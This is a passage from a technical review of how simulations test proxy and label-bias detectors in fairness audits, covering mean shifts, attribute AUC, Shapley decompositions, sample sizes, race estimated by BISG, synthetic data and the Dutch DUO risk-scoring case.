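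In scenario E, the classifier also receives a Brand X purchase score, which is 1 for women and 0 for men, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The score has nothing to do with default, but it has a mean shift of 1.25 and predicts sex with an AUC of 0.81. Women now get a lower predicted risk, and the decomposition attributes the gap to the Brand X score. The decomposition looks much the same as in scenario B, with one feature responsible for the gap, even though the error is now in the labels and not in the feature.

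Scenario F adds a second bias by lowering women's job history by a random amount, about a third of a standard deviation on average, which makes women look riskier. This roughly cancels the effect of the label bias, so there is no measurable gap in the total, but the decomposition shows both parts. Lundberg notes that the cancellation holds only on average. A woman who doesn't shop at Brand X gets a worse credit score than she should, because her job history is lowered and she gets none of the offsetting benefit.

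These cases are easy for a detector because even the smallest shift, in job history, is about 17 standard errors. Each scenario was run once, all with the same seed, so the results show how the decomposition behaves but don't give hit or false-alarm rates.

### Separating label bias from feature bias

After scenario F, an auditor would know that the Brand X score and job history contribute to the gap, but not whether the errors are in those features or in the labels. In scenario G, Lundberg tries to find out by giving the classifier sex as an input. The Brand X score's entire contribution moves to sex, while job history keeps its contribution. Lundberg concludes that the Brand X contribution came entirely from label bias and the job history contribution entirely from feature measurement bias.

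This is only partly right. A least-squares version of the simulation can be solved by hand from the code. The table gives approximate contributions to the gap in average predicted default, in percentage points. Negative numbers mean women's predicted risk is lower.

| Scenario | Job history | Brand X score | Sex | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 0 | not included | not included | 0 |
| E | 0 | −2.8 | not included | −2.8 |
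| F | +4 | −4 | not included | 0 |
| G | +4 | 0 | −14 | −10 |

In scenario E, the Brand X score has an R² of 28% for sex, so the model absorbs 2.8 of the 10 points of label bias. Scenario F has the same label bias, but the Brand X contribution grows to 4 points because women's job histories are now too low. Women therefore default less often than their job histories predict, and the model also uses the Brand X score to correct for this.

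In scenario G, a least-squares model that includes sex exactly reproduces the recorded 10-point gap between men and women. Job history adds about 4 points to women's predicted risk, so the sex term subtracts about 14. Of those 14 points, 10 are label bias and 4 correct for the understated job histories.

If the labels had been correct, the total would have been zero, with job history adding about 5 points and sex subtracting about 5. An auditor following Lundberg's rule would report label bias in a dataset that has none. The comparison shows which contributions come from features standing in for sex, but a contribution from sex itself can mean either that the labels are biased or that the model is correcting a biased feature.

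### Adding a proxy of known strength

Ceccon and colleagues tested whether the attribute AUC responds to proxies by adding an artificial feature to real datasets rather than simulated ones. Like the Brand X score, the feature was the protected attribute plus normally distributed noise. They chose the noise so that the feature's correlation with the attribute was about 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and compared these versions with the original data (correlation 0) and with data that included an exact copy of the attribute (correlation 1). For the medical images, they fed the feature into the second-to-last layer of the neural network.

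Correlation depends on group size, so the table gives the mean shift and the AUC the added feature would have by itself, both for two equal groups and for a group that makes up 11% of the data, as in Folktables.

| Correlation | Shift, equal groups | AUC, equal groups | Shift, 11% group | AUC, 11% group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0.72 |
| 0.50 | 1.15 | 0.79 | 1.85 | 0.90 |
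| 0.75 | 2.27 | 0.95 | 3.62 | 0.99 |

As the added proxy became stronger, the attribute AUC rose, as expected. Two other measures that Ceccon and colleagues tested stayed roughly constant. One was the difference between the groups' shares of the data. The other, separation difference, is meant to detect label bias. To calculate it, they trained a classifier on the recorded labels and compared how well the classifier ranked favourable cases above unfavourable ones, depending on which group each case came from. When they flipped the disadvantaged group's favourable labels instead of strengthening the proxy, separation difference rose and the attribute AUC stayed constant. On Compas, however, separation difference barely changed.

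Some of these results were almost certain from the start. The attribute AUC doesn't use the outcome labels, so flipping them can't change it. A classifier that receives an exact copy of the attribute should reach an AUC of 1. On the chest X-rays, the AUC for predicting sex was already 0.998, so it could hardly increase. Folktables is a better test because its AUC for predicting race started at 0.68.

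Separation difference stayed stable when the researchers added a proxy to data with unchanged labels, which suggests that a proxy doesn't cause this measure to falsely indicate label bias. The attribute AUC became erratic when the researchers removed 95% of the disadvantaged group, so an AUC from a dataset with very few members of a group needs a wide margin of error.

The test only checks whether the measure detects a proxy in the data. Ceccon and colleagues didn't use the added feature to measure how much a proxy of a given strength changes a classifier's decisions, and they give no threshold at which the attribute AUC becomes worrying.

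### A shifted feature that doesn't matter

Mougan and colleagues tested the Equal Treatment Inspector on data where a shifted feature sometimes affects the outcome and sometimes doesn't. They drew 10,000 records with three normally distributed features. X₁ and X₂ are unrelated to the protected attribute. X₃ has correlation γ with a hidden variable that determines the protected attribute: people with values above zero are in one group, and everyone else is in the other. The boosted-tree model receives only the three features.

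As γ rises from 0 to 1, the groups' means on X₃ move apart by 1.6γ. In the paper's "indirect" case, the outcome is a logistic function of X₁ + X₂ + X₃, so the model has to use the shifted feature. In the "uninformative" case, the outcome depends only on X₁ + X₂, so the shifted X₃ is irrelevant. The labels are correct in both cases.

Mougan and colleagues trained four logistic regression inspectors to predict the protected attribute from the model's feature attributions, its outputs, the input features, or the inputs and outputs together. In the uninformative case, an inspector should have an AUC near 0.5 whatever the value of γ. The inspector that used attributions did, but both inspectors that used the inputs had AUCs above 0.5. Those higher AUCs are a false alarm if read as evidence of proxy use, but they correctly show that X₃ reveals group membership.

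In the indirect case, the attributions were a better guide than the outputs, and a formula for normal distributions explains why. If a score has a correlation of ρ with the hidden variable, it predicts group membership with an AUC of

$$\mathrm{AUC}=\frac12+\frac{2}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{\sqrt2}.$$

For X₃ alone, ρ = γ. The output of an accurate model rises with X₁ + X₂ + X₃, and for that sum ρ is only γ/√3, because the two unrelated features add noise.

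| γ | Mean shift of X₃ | AUC using X₃ | AUC using the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| 0.50 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| 0.75 | 1.49 | 0.86 | 0.70 |
| 1.00 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.77 |

An inspector that sees a separate attribution for each feature can ignore X₁ and X₂ and predict group about as well as it could from X₃ alone, which isn't possible from the output alone. At γ = 1, X₃ identifies everyone's group, but the output predicts group with an AUC of only 0.77. The higher AUC from the attributions makes proxy use easier to detect, but the output's AUC is closer to what applicants experience, since the output determines the decisions.

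The indirect case also illustrates the objection to the name "equal treatment". X₃ is relevant and accurately recorded, yet the inspector reports a violation.

A second version added a fourth feature, less strongly correlated with the hidden variable, to test whether the inspector's coefficients identify the right features. In the indirect case, the coefficients for the two unrelated features stayed at zero, while those for the two shifted features grew with γ, faster for the feature with the larger shift. In the uninformative case, all four stayed at zero. Replacing Shapley values with LIME, another method of attributing a prediction to features, gave similar but less stable results.

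These trials use large shifts for most values of γ. Another simulation in the paper is a harder test, although it has no model to audit. It shifts the means of two correlated features by between 0.01 and 0.2 standard deviations, with 1,000 simulated datasets for each shift size. Even at the largest shift, the best classifier would have an AUC of only 0.56. Mougan and colleagues used these datasets to compare two versions of the classifier test. They found that testing whether the AUC differs from 0.5 detects the shift more often than testing the accuracy, which is the version Lopez-Paz and Oquab use.

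### Other ways to generate the data

Not every generator sets the mean shift directly. Zafar and colleagues published one in 2017 that works in the opposite order, starting from the label. Marcinkevičs, Ozkan and Vogt (2022), in *Debiasing Deep Chest X-Ray Classifiers using Intra- and Post-processing Methods*, describe the procedure:

1. Draw the label, with equal chances of 0 and 1.
2. Draw two features from a normal distribution centred on (−2, −2) for label 0 or (2, 2) for label 1.
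3. Rotate the point around the origin by a chosen angle.
4. Work out how much more typical the rotated point is of label 1 than of label 0, and use this as the chance of belonging to group 1.

The angle controls how closely group membership follows the label. With no rotation, people with given features are as likely to belong to group 1 as to have label 1, so the groups differ strongly on the features that predict the label. Marcinkevičs and colleagues found that angles closer to zero led to classifiers with larger gaps in selection rates and equal opportunity.

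This generator makes it easy to produce datasets with more or less disparity, but it is less useful for testing proxy detectors. The researcher sets the angle and has to calculate the resulting mean shifts afterwards. Group membership also depends only on the two features, so among people with the same features, the label is unrelated to group membership and g is zero. The generator therefore never produces label bias and can't reproduce Lundberg's scenario E.

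Marcinkevičs and colleagues made the problem harder by passing the two features through a randomly generated neural network, which produces a larger set of features in which a linear boundary can't separate the classes. They also adapted a second generator from Loh and colleagues. It draws the protected attribute independently of ten features, then raises one group's chance of a favourable label only for people in certain categories of one feature.

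They report that the classifier's gap in selection rates or equal opportunity grows with the size of this advantage. But with the recipe as written, a classifier trained on the ten features can't produce a gap in selection rates except by chance, because no feature is related to the attribute. Only the equal opportunity gap can grow, because it compares people with the same label, and the labels depend on group. This setup is another form of Lundberg's scenario D.

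Baumann and colleagues' 2023 generator, *Bias on Demand*, is of the same kind. Ceccon and colleagues cite it for covering kinds of data bias beyond the three they studied.

### Estimating the size of the gap

Detecting a demographic parity gap is easier than measuring it precisely. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) simulates auditors who estimate this gap for classifiers they haven't seen before.

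They trained 1,650 small neural networks, each on 5,000 records. Each network took the protected attribute and four other features as inputs. For each new dataset, they drew each group's mean on each of the four features at random from between −1 and 1. They also drew each feature's spread at random for each group, so the groups differed in more than their means. A randomly generated neural network produced the labels. To get a wide range of gaps, they added a term to the training objective that penalised the gap in some networks and rewarded it in others.

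The auditor is another neural network that estimates the gap from between 4 and 100 queries, half from each group, and the classifier's responses to them. Goyal and colleagues trained it on 1,155 classifiers whose gaps they had measured and tested it on 253 others. They varied the number of queries, the auditor's size and its access to the classifier's internal computations.

Among auditors with at least 10,000 parameters, increasing the number of queries lowered the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. Making the auditor larger lowered it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's internal computations lowered it by only 1 to 3 points. Goyal and colleagues explain that the gap is a difference between two averages of the classifier's outputs, so the outputs already contain the necessary information.

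The number of queries limits how precisely an auditor can measure a gap in approval rates. If the auditor just compares the rates in the two halves of the sample, and both are near 50%, the standard error of the estimated gap is 1/√n for n queries. That is 50 percentage points with 4 queries, 10 points with 100, and 1 point with 10,000. An auditor trained on many similar classifiers can do better, but real auditors rarely have such a collection to learn from.

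The simulation doesn't test proxy detection. The classifiers receive the protected attribute, so their gaps combine its direct use with the use of proxies, and the auditor estimates only the total. The design also has no null case, because the group means are random and the code caps each feature's spread at 1.5 times the typical difference between the groups' averages. The combined shift D across the four features is therefore practically always at least 1.33, which corresponds to an attribute AUC of at least 0.83. Because the datasets all contain fairly strong proxies, the study can't show how often an auditor would report a gap between groups that are alike.

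### A minimal set of test cases

Four cases are enough to expose the main differences between detectors. Suppose there are two groups of equal size and two independent features, X₁ and X₂, each normally distributed with a within-group standard deviation of 1. The true outcome is a weighted sum of the features plus noise. If the labels are correct and the model learns the right weights, the formulas give the following answers:

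| Case | Shifts of X₁ and X₂ | Weights of X₁ and X₂ | Attribute AUC | Contributions to the gap | Total gap in average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Null | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.50 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Shifted and used | 0.5, 0 | 1, 1 | 0.64 | 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| Shifted but unused | 0.5, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.64 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| Cancelling shifts | 0.5, −0.5 | 1, 1 | 0.69 | 0.5, −0.5 | 0 |

If a lender approved everyone with an above-average score, the demographic parity gap would be 14 percentage points in the second case and zero in the other three.

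A test that uses only the features, such as a t-test or the attribute AUC, can't distinguish the second case from the third. Comparing average scores or approval rates gets both right but can't distinguish the fourth case from the null case. Dividing the gap among the features distinguishes all the cases where the model uses a shifted feature, and correctly gives zero for the null and unused cases.

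The same four cases can also test for label bias. If one group's recorded outcomes include an added constant g, a linear model absorbs a fraction R² of it. That fraction is zero in the null case, 6% when one feature is shifted and 11% when both are. The feature that was shifted but unused now receives some weight, as the Brand X score did, so a detector that found no proxy use before should now find it. How large g must be for this to happen depends on the sample size.

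The researcher should repeat each case, especially the null case, with many seeds, and should also try smaller shifts, such as 0.05, 0.1 and 0.2. A detector with a false-alarm rate of 5% would raise no false alarms in ten runs about 60% of the time, and a worse detector could also raise none. With 1,000 runs, the standard error of the measured rate would be about 0.7 percentage points for the 5% detector. Each extra feature tested adds to the chance of a false alarm, so the researcher should count alarms per dataset as well as per feature.

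## What simulations with shifted means cannot show

A detector can pass all four of those test cases and still mislead an auditor who runs it on a lender's real records, which may have correlated features, wrong group labels and too few people.

### Two worlds with the same data

Suppose a lender's records show average incomes of 50,000 in group a and 45,000 in group b, with a standard deviation of 10,000 in each, so the mean shift is 0.5 standard deviations. Group b could actually earn less, or both groups could have the same true incomes and the records could understate everyone's income in group b by 5,000. Recorded income has the same distribution in both cases, so any test that uses only recorded income and group membership must give the same result.

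Accurate repayment records would separate the two worlds. Suppose a repayment score equals true income in thousands plus noise. In the accurate world, people with the same recorded income repay equally well in both groups. In the under-reporting world, members of group b repay 5 points better than their recorded income predicts. But suppose the lender in that world also marks late payments more strictly for group b, which takes 5 points off its recorded scores. The two errors then hide each other:

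| Average | Accurate world, a and b | Under-reporting world, a and b |
|---|---|---|
| True income (thousands) | 50, 45 | 50, 50 |
| Recorded income (thousands) | 50, 45 | 50, 45 |
| True repayment score | 50, 45 | 50, 50 |
| Recorded repayment score | 50, 45 | 50, 45 |

Group, recorded income and recorded repayment now have the same joint distribution in both worlds, so the lender would train the same model and an auditor would get the same attribute AUC, Shapley values and gap. But the model is right on average about both groups in the accurate world, and underrates group b by 5 points in the under-reporting world. A larger sample or a better detector wouldn't help the auditor determine which world the data came from.

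*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* contains a construction of this kind with two worlds, only one of which looks like profiling. Group (A) and outcome are both coded −1 or 1. In the profiling world, the outcome depends directly on group: 88% of one group and 12% of the other have a favourable outcome. A feature X₂, such as financial activity, equals the outcome plus noise with a standard deviation of 1. The log-odds of a favourable outcome are 2A + 2X₂, so the best score is A + X₂, which raises or lowers people's scores according to their group. In the other world, a single feature X₃, such as wealth, determines the log-odds of a favourable outcome, which are 2X₃, so the best score is X₃ alone.

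If X₃ has the same distribution as A + X₂ in each group, the two formulas are the same. No test based on outcomes, groups and scores can then distinguish the two scenarios, so any such test must classify both scores as fair or both as unfair. Observing all the features hardly helps, because X₃ = A + X₂ is consistent with either causal structure.

Two sound detectors can also give different results because they treat a shifted feature differently. *FlipTest* (2019) simulates a risk model whose only input is the number of prior arrests. The model rates people with no arrests as low risk and those with two or more as high risk, and picks at random for people with exactly one. FairTest, an older tool, found a correlation of about 0.25 to 0.29 between group and risk rating, but the correlation fell in every subgroup it examined. FlipTest, which pairs each person with a statistical counterpart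 in the other group, found that everyone in the set it flagged had more arrests than their counterpart, by 1.44 on average. The FairTest result suits an auditor who thinks arrests justify the difference in ratings, while the FlipTest result suits one who distrusts the arrest records. The simulation can't show which auditor is right, because it generates arrests but not the conduct behind them.

*Causal Fairness Analysis* (2022) states that the full causal model can almost never be recovered from observational data alone. The best remedy is to add information from outside the dataset. In *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024) work out when a second record of the outcome can expose bias in the first. Their leading example is an American care programme that selected patients by predicted healthcare spending. The model predicted spending well for all groups,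 so an audit against spending looked reassuring. But among patients with the same score, Black patients had more chronic conditions than White patients, because unequal access to care had reduced spending on them.

The lender could do the same with repayment records from another company. In the under-reporting world, those records would show members of group b with a repayment rate 5 points higher than others with the same model score. This works only if the other company's records are sound. If the two sets of records disagree, the lender can't tell from that alone which is biased, and if they agree, the second set may just be too noisy to show a difference. Mhasawade and colleagues note that concluding from agreement that there is no bias needs extra assumptions, which they leave to future work. Checking a sample of recorded incomes against tax returns would be more direct.

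### Groups that differ without a shift in means

Suppose a feature follows a normal distribution with mean 0 in both groups, but with variance 1 in the first and variance 4 in the second. If a lender approves everyone above 1, it approves 15.9% of the first group and 30.9% of the second. The employer's mean shift of 0.5 produced the same rates, but here the means are equal. If the lender lowers the cutoff to −1, it favors the first group instead, approving 84.1% of the first and 69.1% of the second.

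A t-test detects no difference in means here, and no linear model can predict the group better than a constant. A flexible model can, by using the feature's distance from zero, and its AUC of 0.70 matches what a mean shift of 0.76 would give. If the labels are biased against one group, a linear model picks up none of that bias through this feature, while a perfectly fitted flexible model picks up about 16%.

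Comparing each feature's whole distribution would catch this difference in spread, but not a difference in how features vary together. Suppose income and savings each follow a standard normal distribution in both groups, but their correlation is 0.5 in one group and −0.5 in the other. Guessing from the sign of their product identifies a person's group correctly two thirds of the time. A lender that requires both to be above average approves a third of the first group and a sixth of the second.

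A detector that misses differences in spread and correlation would still get a perfect score in a simulation that only shifts means. Varying spreads and correlations as well would reveal the problem, and some detectors already test for more than differences in means. *FairTree* (Debelak, 2026) adapts a method from educational testing to check whether a model's errors differ between groups in their average or in their spread. For example, a program that grades essays might consistently mark non-native speakers down, or it might grade some of them accurately and others arbitrarily, in which case their average error could be zero.

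The faster version of the test works as follows for a numeric characteristic such as age:

1. Sort people by age and calculate each person's error, the prediction minus the recorded outcome.
2. Subtract the overall average error, then keep a running total, scaled for sample size and spread.
3. If errors are unrelated to age, the total wanders near zero. If it strays further than 1.358 from zero, report a difference in average error at the 5% level.
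4. Repeat the procedure with squared errors to look for a difference in spread. If step 3 found a break, first subtract the average error on each side of it, so that the test doesn't mistake a shift in the mean for a change in spread.

Debelak's simulations include a null case and mean differences up to 0.4, with samples of 100 to 1,000. False alarms stayed at an acceptable level, and this version of the test detected more real differences than one based on reshuffling the data. But the test measures errors against recorded outcomes, so label bias can still distort its results.

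### Designs that make detection easy

The ten features with shifts of 1 that together predicted the group with an AUC of 0.99 were independent. If every pair instead has a within-group correlation of ρ and all k shifts are d in the same direction, the combined shift is

$$D=\sqrt{\frac{k\,d^2}{1+(k-1)\rho}}.$$

With ρ = 0.5, the same ten shifts give a D of 1.35 and an AUC of 0.83, and adding more features of the same kind cannot raise the AUC above 0.84. Because the result depends heavily on the correlation, a researcher has to choose a realistic value to learn whether weak proxies add up in practice.

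Most of Lundberg's scenarios also change only one thing at a time, so a method that simply named the most shifted feature would often appear to have found the cause. Suppose instead that a group's true income is 0.3 standard deviations lower and that the records understate it by another 0.2. A decomposition would assign the whole shift of 0.5 to income and could not separate the real difference from the recording error.

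Lundberg's model also has no interactions between features, so simulations with it cannot show that equalising an interacting feature across groups may remove more or less of the gap than Shapley values assign to that feature. Without interactions, equalising a feature removes exactly its contribution to the gap, provided the lender doesn't retrain the model. Suppose instead that a score multiplies two features that each average 0 in one group and 1 in the other, and that are independent within each group. The gap in average score is 1, and Shapley values assign half to each feature. If the lender adjusts one feature to average 0 in both groups, the whole gap disappears, but if the lender adjusts it to average 1 in both groups, the whole gap remains.

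Relying on a single random seed is riskiest when a result lies near a cutoff. *Same Model, Different People* (2026) reports audits that ran the same models and changed only the numerical settings. Six of the 17 pass-or-fail verdicts whose sampling interval included the cutoff of 0.05 flipped, compared with none of the 43 whose interval excluded it. The split was made after the fact, and most of the contrast comes from the smaller tabular models, but the result supports reporting an interval for every verdict.

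These faults are easy to fix. A harder problem is that the person who invents a detector usually writes the generator too. Debelak designed the simulations that compared FairTree with SliceLine, a rival tool that assumes categorical features. Sharma's simulated pocket fitted exactly into one decile, the unit that Sharma's test examines. Neither choice is dishonest, and both simulations show something real about the method. But inventors naturally simulate the problem their method was built to solve, so success there is weak evidence of how the method would perform on data chosen by someone else.

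### How many people a test needs

A researcher can generate 100,000 people as easily as 1,000. An auditor has to work with the applicants there were. To detect a mean shift d with a two-sided test, each group needs about

$$n=\frac{2\,(z_{1-\alpha/2}+z_{\text{power}})^2}{d^2}$$

people, where α is the false-alarm rate and the z values come from the normal distribution. For 80% power at the 5% level, the bracket is 1.96 + 0.84. An auditor who screens 100 features can limit false alarms with a Bonferroni correction, which tests each feature at 0.05%. This raises 1.96 to 3.48.

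| Mean shift | People per group, one feature | People per group, 100 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 63 | 150 |
| 0.2 | 390 | 930 |
| 0.1 | 1,600 | 3,700 |
| 0.05 | 6,300 | 15,000 |

If one group is very large, the other needs about half as many people as it would if the groups were equal in size. But when the smaller group has 100 people in a dataset of 10,000, the chance of detecting a shift of 0.1 in a single feature is only 17%.

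Detecting gaps in decisions takes similarly large samples. A yes-or-no decision with a rate near 50% has a standard deviation of 0.5, so a gap of 5 percentage points is equivalent to a shift of 0.1 standard deviations and takes about 1,600 people per group to detect. The equal opportunity gap is measured only among people with a favourable true outcome, so if they make up a tenth of each group, the auditor needs about 16,000 people per group. *KAISEN* (2026), which audits clinical risk models, simulated the chance of detecting a 5-point gap in error rates. Its table gives 73% with 8,000 people per group (rounded up to 80% in the text) and 88% with 12,000. No subgroup in its benchmark had as many as 8,000 people.

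The problem is worst for groups defined by several characteristics at once, such as older Black women. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) proposes a demographic parity test that depends on group size. The auditor counts approvals and rejections inside and outside the group. If all four counts are at least 30, the auditor uses a standard large-sample test. Otherwise, the auditor updates a flat prior with the four counts, draws many sets of rates from the posterior and calculates the demographic parity gap for each. If the middle 95% of those gaps excludes zero, the auditor reports a violation.

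The method also shows when a group is too small to test. A two-sided 5% test reports a disadvantage only if the chance of that many rejections or more is at most 2.5%. If a model rejects half of all applicants, a group of 10 needs at least 9 rejections, since 8 or more would happen by chance 5.5% of the time. If the model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members even if all of them are rejected, since the chance of 35 rejections in a row is 0.9³⁵, or 2.5%. At that rejection rate, the test can't detect any disadvantage in a smaller group.

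Ferrara and colleagues trained models on 20 random splits each of the Adult and Compas datasets, and compared their test with a fixed rule that flags any gap above 10 points. For one small Compas group, the fixed rule flagged a violation in about half the splits, while their test flagged none. For one large Adult group, the fixed rule missed a smaller gap that their test detected. In the thesis, Ferrara uses the phrase "the illusion of precision" for the false confidence that single estimates give.

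Like a t-test, this test will flag trivial gaps in very large groups. The procedure also uses the same significance level for every group. The race, age and sex categories in the Adult dataset define up to 89 groups and combinations, so an auditor should expect about four false alarms from an unbiased model.

A group that is too small to test may still face discrimination. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends calling such a group unresolved, reporting the smallest gap the data could have revealed, and collecting more data or pooling groups where possible. If the group is still too small and someone suspects harm, it recommends using evidence about the process instead: which features the model uses, how group membership could affect them, and what the organisation is known to have done.

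### Group labels guessed from names and addresses

In a simulation, the researcher knows everyone's group, but American lenders generally may not ask applicants their race for loans other than mortgages. They often estimate it with Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which combines a surname with an address. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to a group, giving odds of 1.5 to 1. If the group's members are four times as likely as other people to live in the applicant's neighbourhood, the odds rise to 6 to 1, a probability of 86%.

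Errors in the labels blur a mean shift. If the errors are unrelated to the feature, the measured difference between averages is the true difference times

$$P(A=1\mid \text{labelled } 1)-P(A=1\mid \text{labelled } 0).$$

Suppose a group makes up 10% of applicants, and the method misses 30% of its members and wrongly labels 5% of everyone else as members. The labels are then right for 92.5% of people. But only 61% of the people labelled as members belong to the group, and 3% of those labelled as non-members also belong, so the auditor measures about 57% of the true difference. Detecting the difference takes about three times as many people as it would with correct labels.

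Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, derive this result for several groups. Each measured group effect becomes a weighted mixture of the true effects, which pulls the estimates towards the majority's effect even when most labels are right. In their data, which link car insurance premiums in North Carolina to voters' self-reported race, labelling errors also varied with the racial composition and wealth of an area. These errors remained correlated with prices after the usual controls, so measured gaps could be too small or too large.

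The measured gap can be larger than the true one. Suppose half of a minority lives in a segregated area and earns 40,000 on average, while the other half lives in mixed areas and averages 50,000, the same as the majority. If the method identifies only those in the segregated area and labels the rest as majority, the measured gap is 10,000, twice the true gap of 5,000.

The measured disparity also depends on how an auditor uses the probabilities. One approach counts someone with an 86% probability as 0.86 of a member. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) cites a study of small-business loans in which this gave an approval gap of 1.4 percentage points, compared with 2.3 when the researchers estimated race from images, which is also an imperfect method. Another approach is to apply a cutoff. *External Evaluation of Discrimination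 Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) reports that Meta's system for reducing racial disparities in advertising used 50%, and warns that ignoring errors in the labels may understate disparities.

Estimating the protected attribute also distorts tests of single features. Sharma gives an example with two equal groups and an estimator that assigns a membership probability of 0.9 to every member of one group and 0.1 to everyone else. If members make up 95% of a region, their estimated share is 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1, or 0.86, and the region passes a test that it should fail. Sharma's correction lowers the threshold to 0.86 as well. The correction fails when the feature under test was also used to make the estimate. For example, if a lender tests postcodes against race estimated from postcodes, the test partly compares postcodes with themselves.

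Every correction relies on assumptions. Xin and colleagues review one by McCartan and co-authors that assumes surnames are unrelated to the outcome among people with the same race, location and other recorded characteristics. They also review work by Kallus and co-authors, who report the range of gaps compatible with the data instead of a single number. This shows the uncertainty, but the range may be wide. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (2026) describes a working system based on BISG that carries the probabilities through to the final estimate. It lists further sources of error, including the use of only six racial categories and accuracy that varies with age. A sample with self-reported race lets the auditor measure the errors. In a simulation, the researcher should add labelling errors that depend on the shifted feature, since random errors reproduce only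 the blurring.

### Synthetic data learned from real data

Researchers can get realistic features by training a generator on real records and sampling artificial people from it. The features then have plausible distributions and correlations, but the generator may distort one group's data more than another's.

Andrey, Le Bars and colleagues (2026), in *Disparate Impact in Synthetic Data Generation*, tested several generators on nearly 490,000 American census records, with about ten times as many White people as Black people. They cross-tabulated every pair of columns and measured the percentage of records that would have to move between cells for the synthetic counts to match the real ones. The table gives the average for two generators, AIM and MST, without added privacy noise.

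| Generator | White men | White women | Black men | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIM, one model for everyone | 3.2 | 3.5 | 12.0 | 11.2 |
| AIM, a separate model for each group | 1.6 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| MST, one model for everyone | 7.6 | 6.9 | 16.0 | 16.4 |
| MST, a separate model for each group | 4.8 | 5.0 | 6.9 | 6.3 |

Some difference would remain even with a perfect generator, because small samples vary more by chance, but this variation can't explain errors three or four times as large. In experiments with artificial data, Andrey and colleagues traced the disparity to smaller samples, more complicated relationships within a group, and the noise that some generators add to protect privacy. A generator may also fit a structure that suits the majority but is too simple for the minority.

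In proxy tests, the generator can therefore create or erase the shift under study. MST links the columns in a tree, keeping only the strongest connections. Suppose group membership correlates at 0.5 with education and 0.4 with job tenure, and education correlates at 0.5 with tenure. The tree keeps the two stronger links, and if the relationships are roughly linear, the synthetic correlation between group and tenure is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. With two equal groups, the mean shift in tenure falls from 0.87 to 0.52. A detector that reported the real shift of 0.87 would be wrong about the synthetic data.

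Training a separate model for each group helps, as the table shows, but hardly at all when the privacy noise is strong. It can also make a classifier trained on the generated data perform worse. With one generator, separate models cut the loss in AUC for White men from 5.4 to 2.7 points but raised it for Black men from 6.1 to 8.3.

*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) gives more reason for optimism about measuring overall gaps in a model's decisions. It builds synthetic test data for auditors who have no complete dataset, and finds that fairness measures calculated on the synthetic data closely match those from real data. But the researchers could check the match only because they had the real data, which those auditors lack.

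### Planting bias in real records

Another way to get realistic features is to keep the real records and add a known error to them, as Ceccon and colleagues did when they flipped labels. Real records may already contain bias, so the researcher knows only how much was added. It therefore makes sense to measure how much a detector's output changes between the original and the altered data.

Two measurement errors can shift a group's mean by the same amount but differ in how clearly they reveal group membership. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) simulates feature measurement bias by setting one feature to 0 for some members of the minority. In the income example, setting 10% of group b's incomes to 0 lowers its average from 50,000 to 45,000, the same reduction as understating every income by 5,000. But nobody else has an income of 0, so that value identifies a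 member of group b. A test for values that reveal group membership would flag the zeros but miss the 5,000 understatement across the whole group.

Researchers can also create a null case from real records by shuffling the group labels at random. The features keep their skewed shapes and correlations, but none has any true relationship to the group. This is a tougher check on false alarms than simulating independent normal features, and it takes almost no extra work. Shuffling can't produce the harder null case, in which the groups differ for legitimate reasons and the labels and features are sound.

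In *Stress-testing Fairness Mitigation Techniques under Distribution Shift using Synthetic Data*, Bhanot, Baldini and colleagues resampled real records to test reweighing, an existing repair method that gives some training records more weight than others. They varied one group's share of the data and one outcome's share, each from 10% to 90%, which made 81 scenarios for each dataset, and ran each scenario with ten seeds. On hospital records, reweighing usually kept the gap in error rates between Black and White patients below the researchers' limit of 0.1. On Adult, it failed to keep the gap between men and women below that limit in almost every scenario, and in some it did worse than no repair.

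The resampling doesn't change how the features are distributed among people in the same group with the same outcome, so it can't introduce a new proxy. Because it draws records with replacement before splitting the data, copies of one person's record can appear in both the training and test data.

*When Fair Classification Meets Noisy Protected Attributes* (Ghosh, Kvitca and Wilson, 2023) is a broader comparison of 14 classifiers, most of them designed by other researchers to reduce unfairness. It used four real datasets and added varying amounts of error to the recorded sex. Four of the fair classifiers did consistently well, including one that never uses sex, but the best choice changed from one dataset to the next, which is a good reason to distrust a ranking based on a single generator. Both studies tested repair methods, but a comparison of proxy detectors could follow the same plan.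 People who designed none of the detectors would choose the datasets, plant the errors and keep the answers hidden until every detector had run.

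## Detection in real systems

Between 2012 and 2023, the Dutch student finance agency DUO scored more than 350,000 students on how likely they were to be claiming a grant improperly. Students who lived away from their parents received a larger grant, and some registered at another address while still living at home. DUO's scoring rule used a student's type of education, age and distance from their parents' address, but not ethnicity or migration background. This is a rare case where the mechanism can be checked outside simulation, because the score table is public and Statistics Netherlands later supplied figures on the students' backgrounds.

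### A rule that nobody trained

*Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reproduces the table. DUO looked up a number for the student's age and distance from their parents, sometimes added up to 30 points based on the ages in its records, and multiplied the result by a factor for education. The factor was 1.2 for the lowest vocational courses and 0.8 for university. A score of 60 or more meant high risk. A 19-year-old living 5 to 10 km from their parents scored 78, or high risk, in the lowest vocational courses but only 52 at university.

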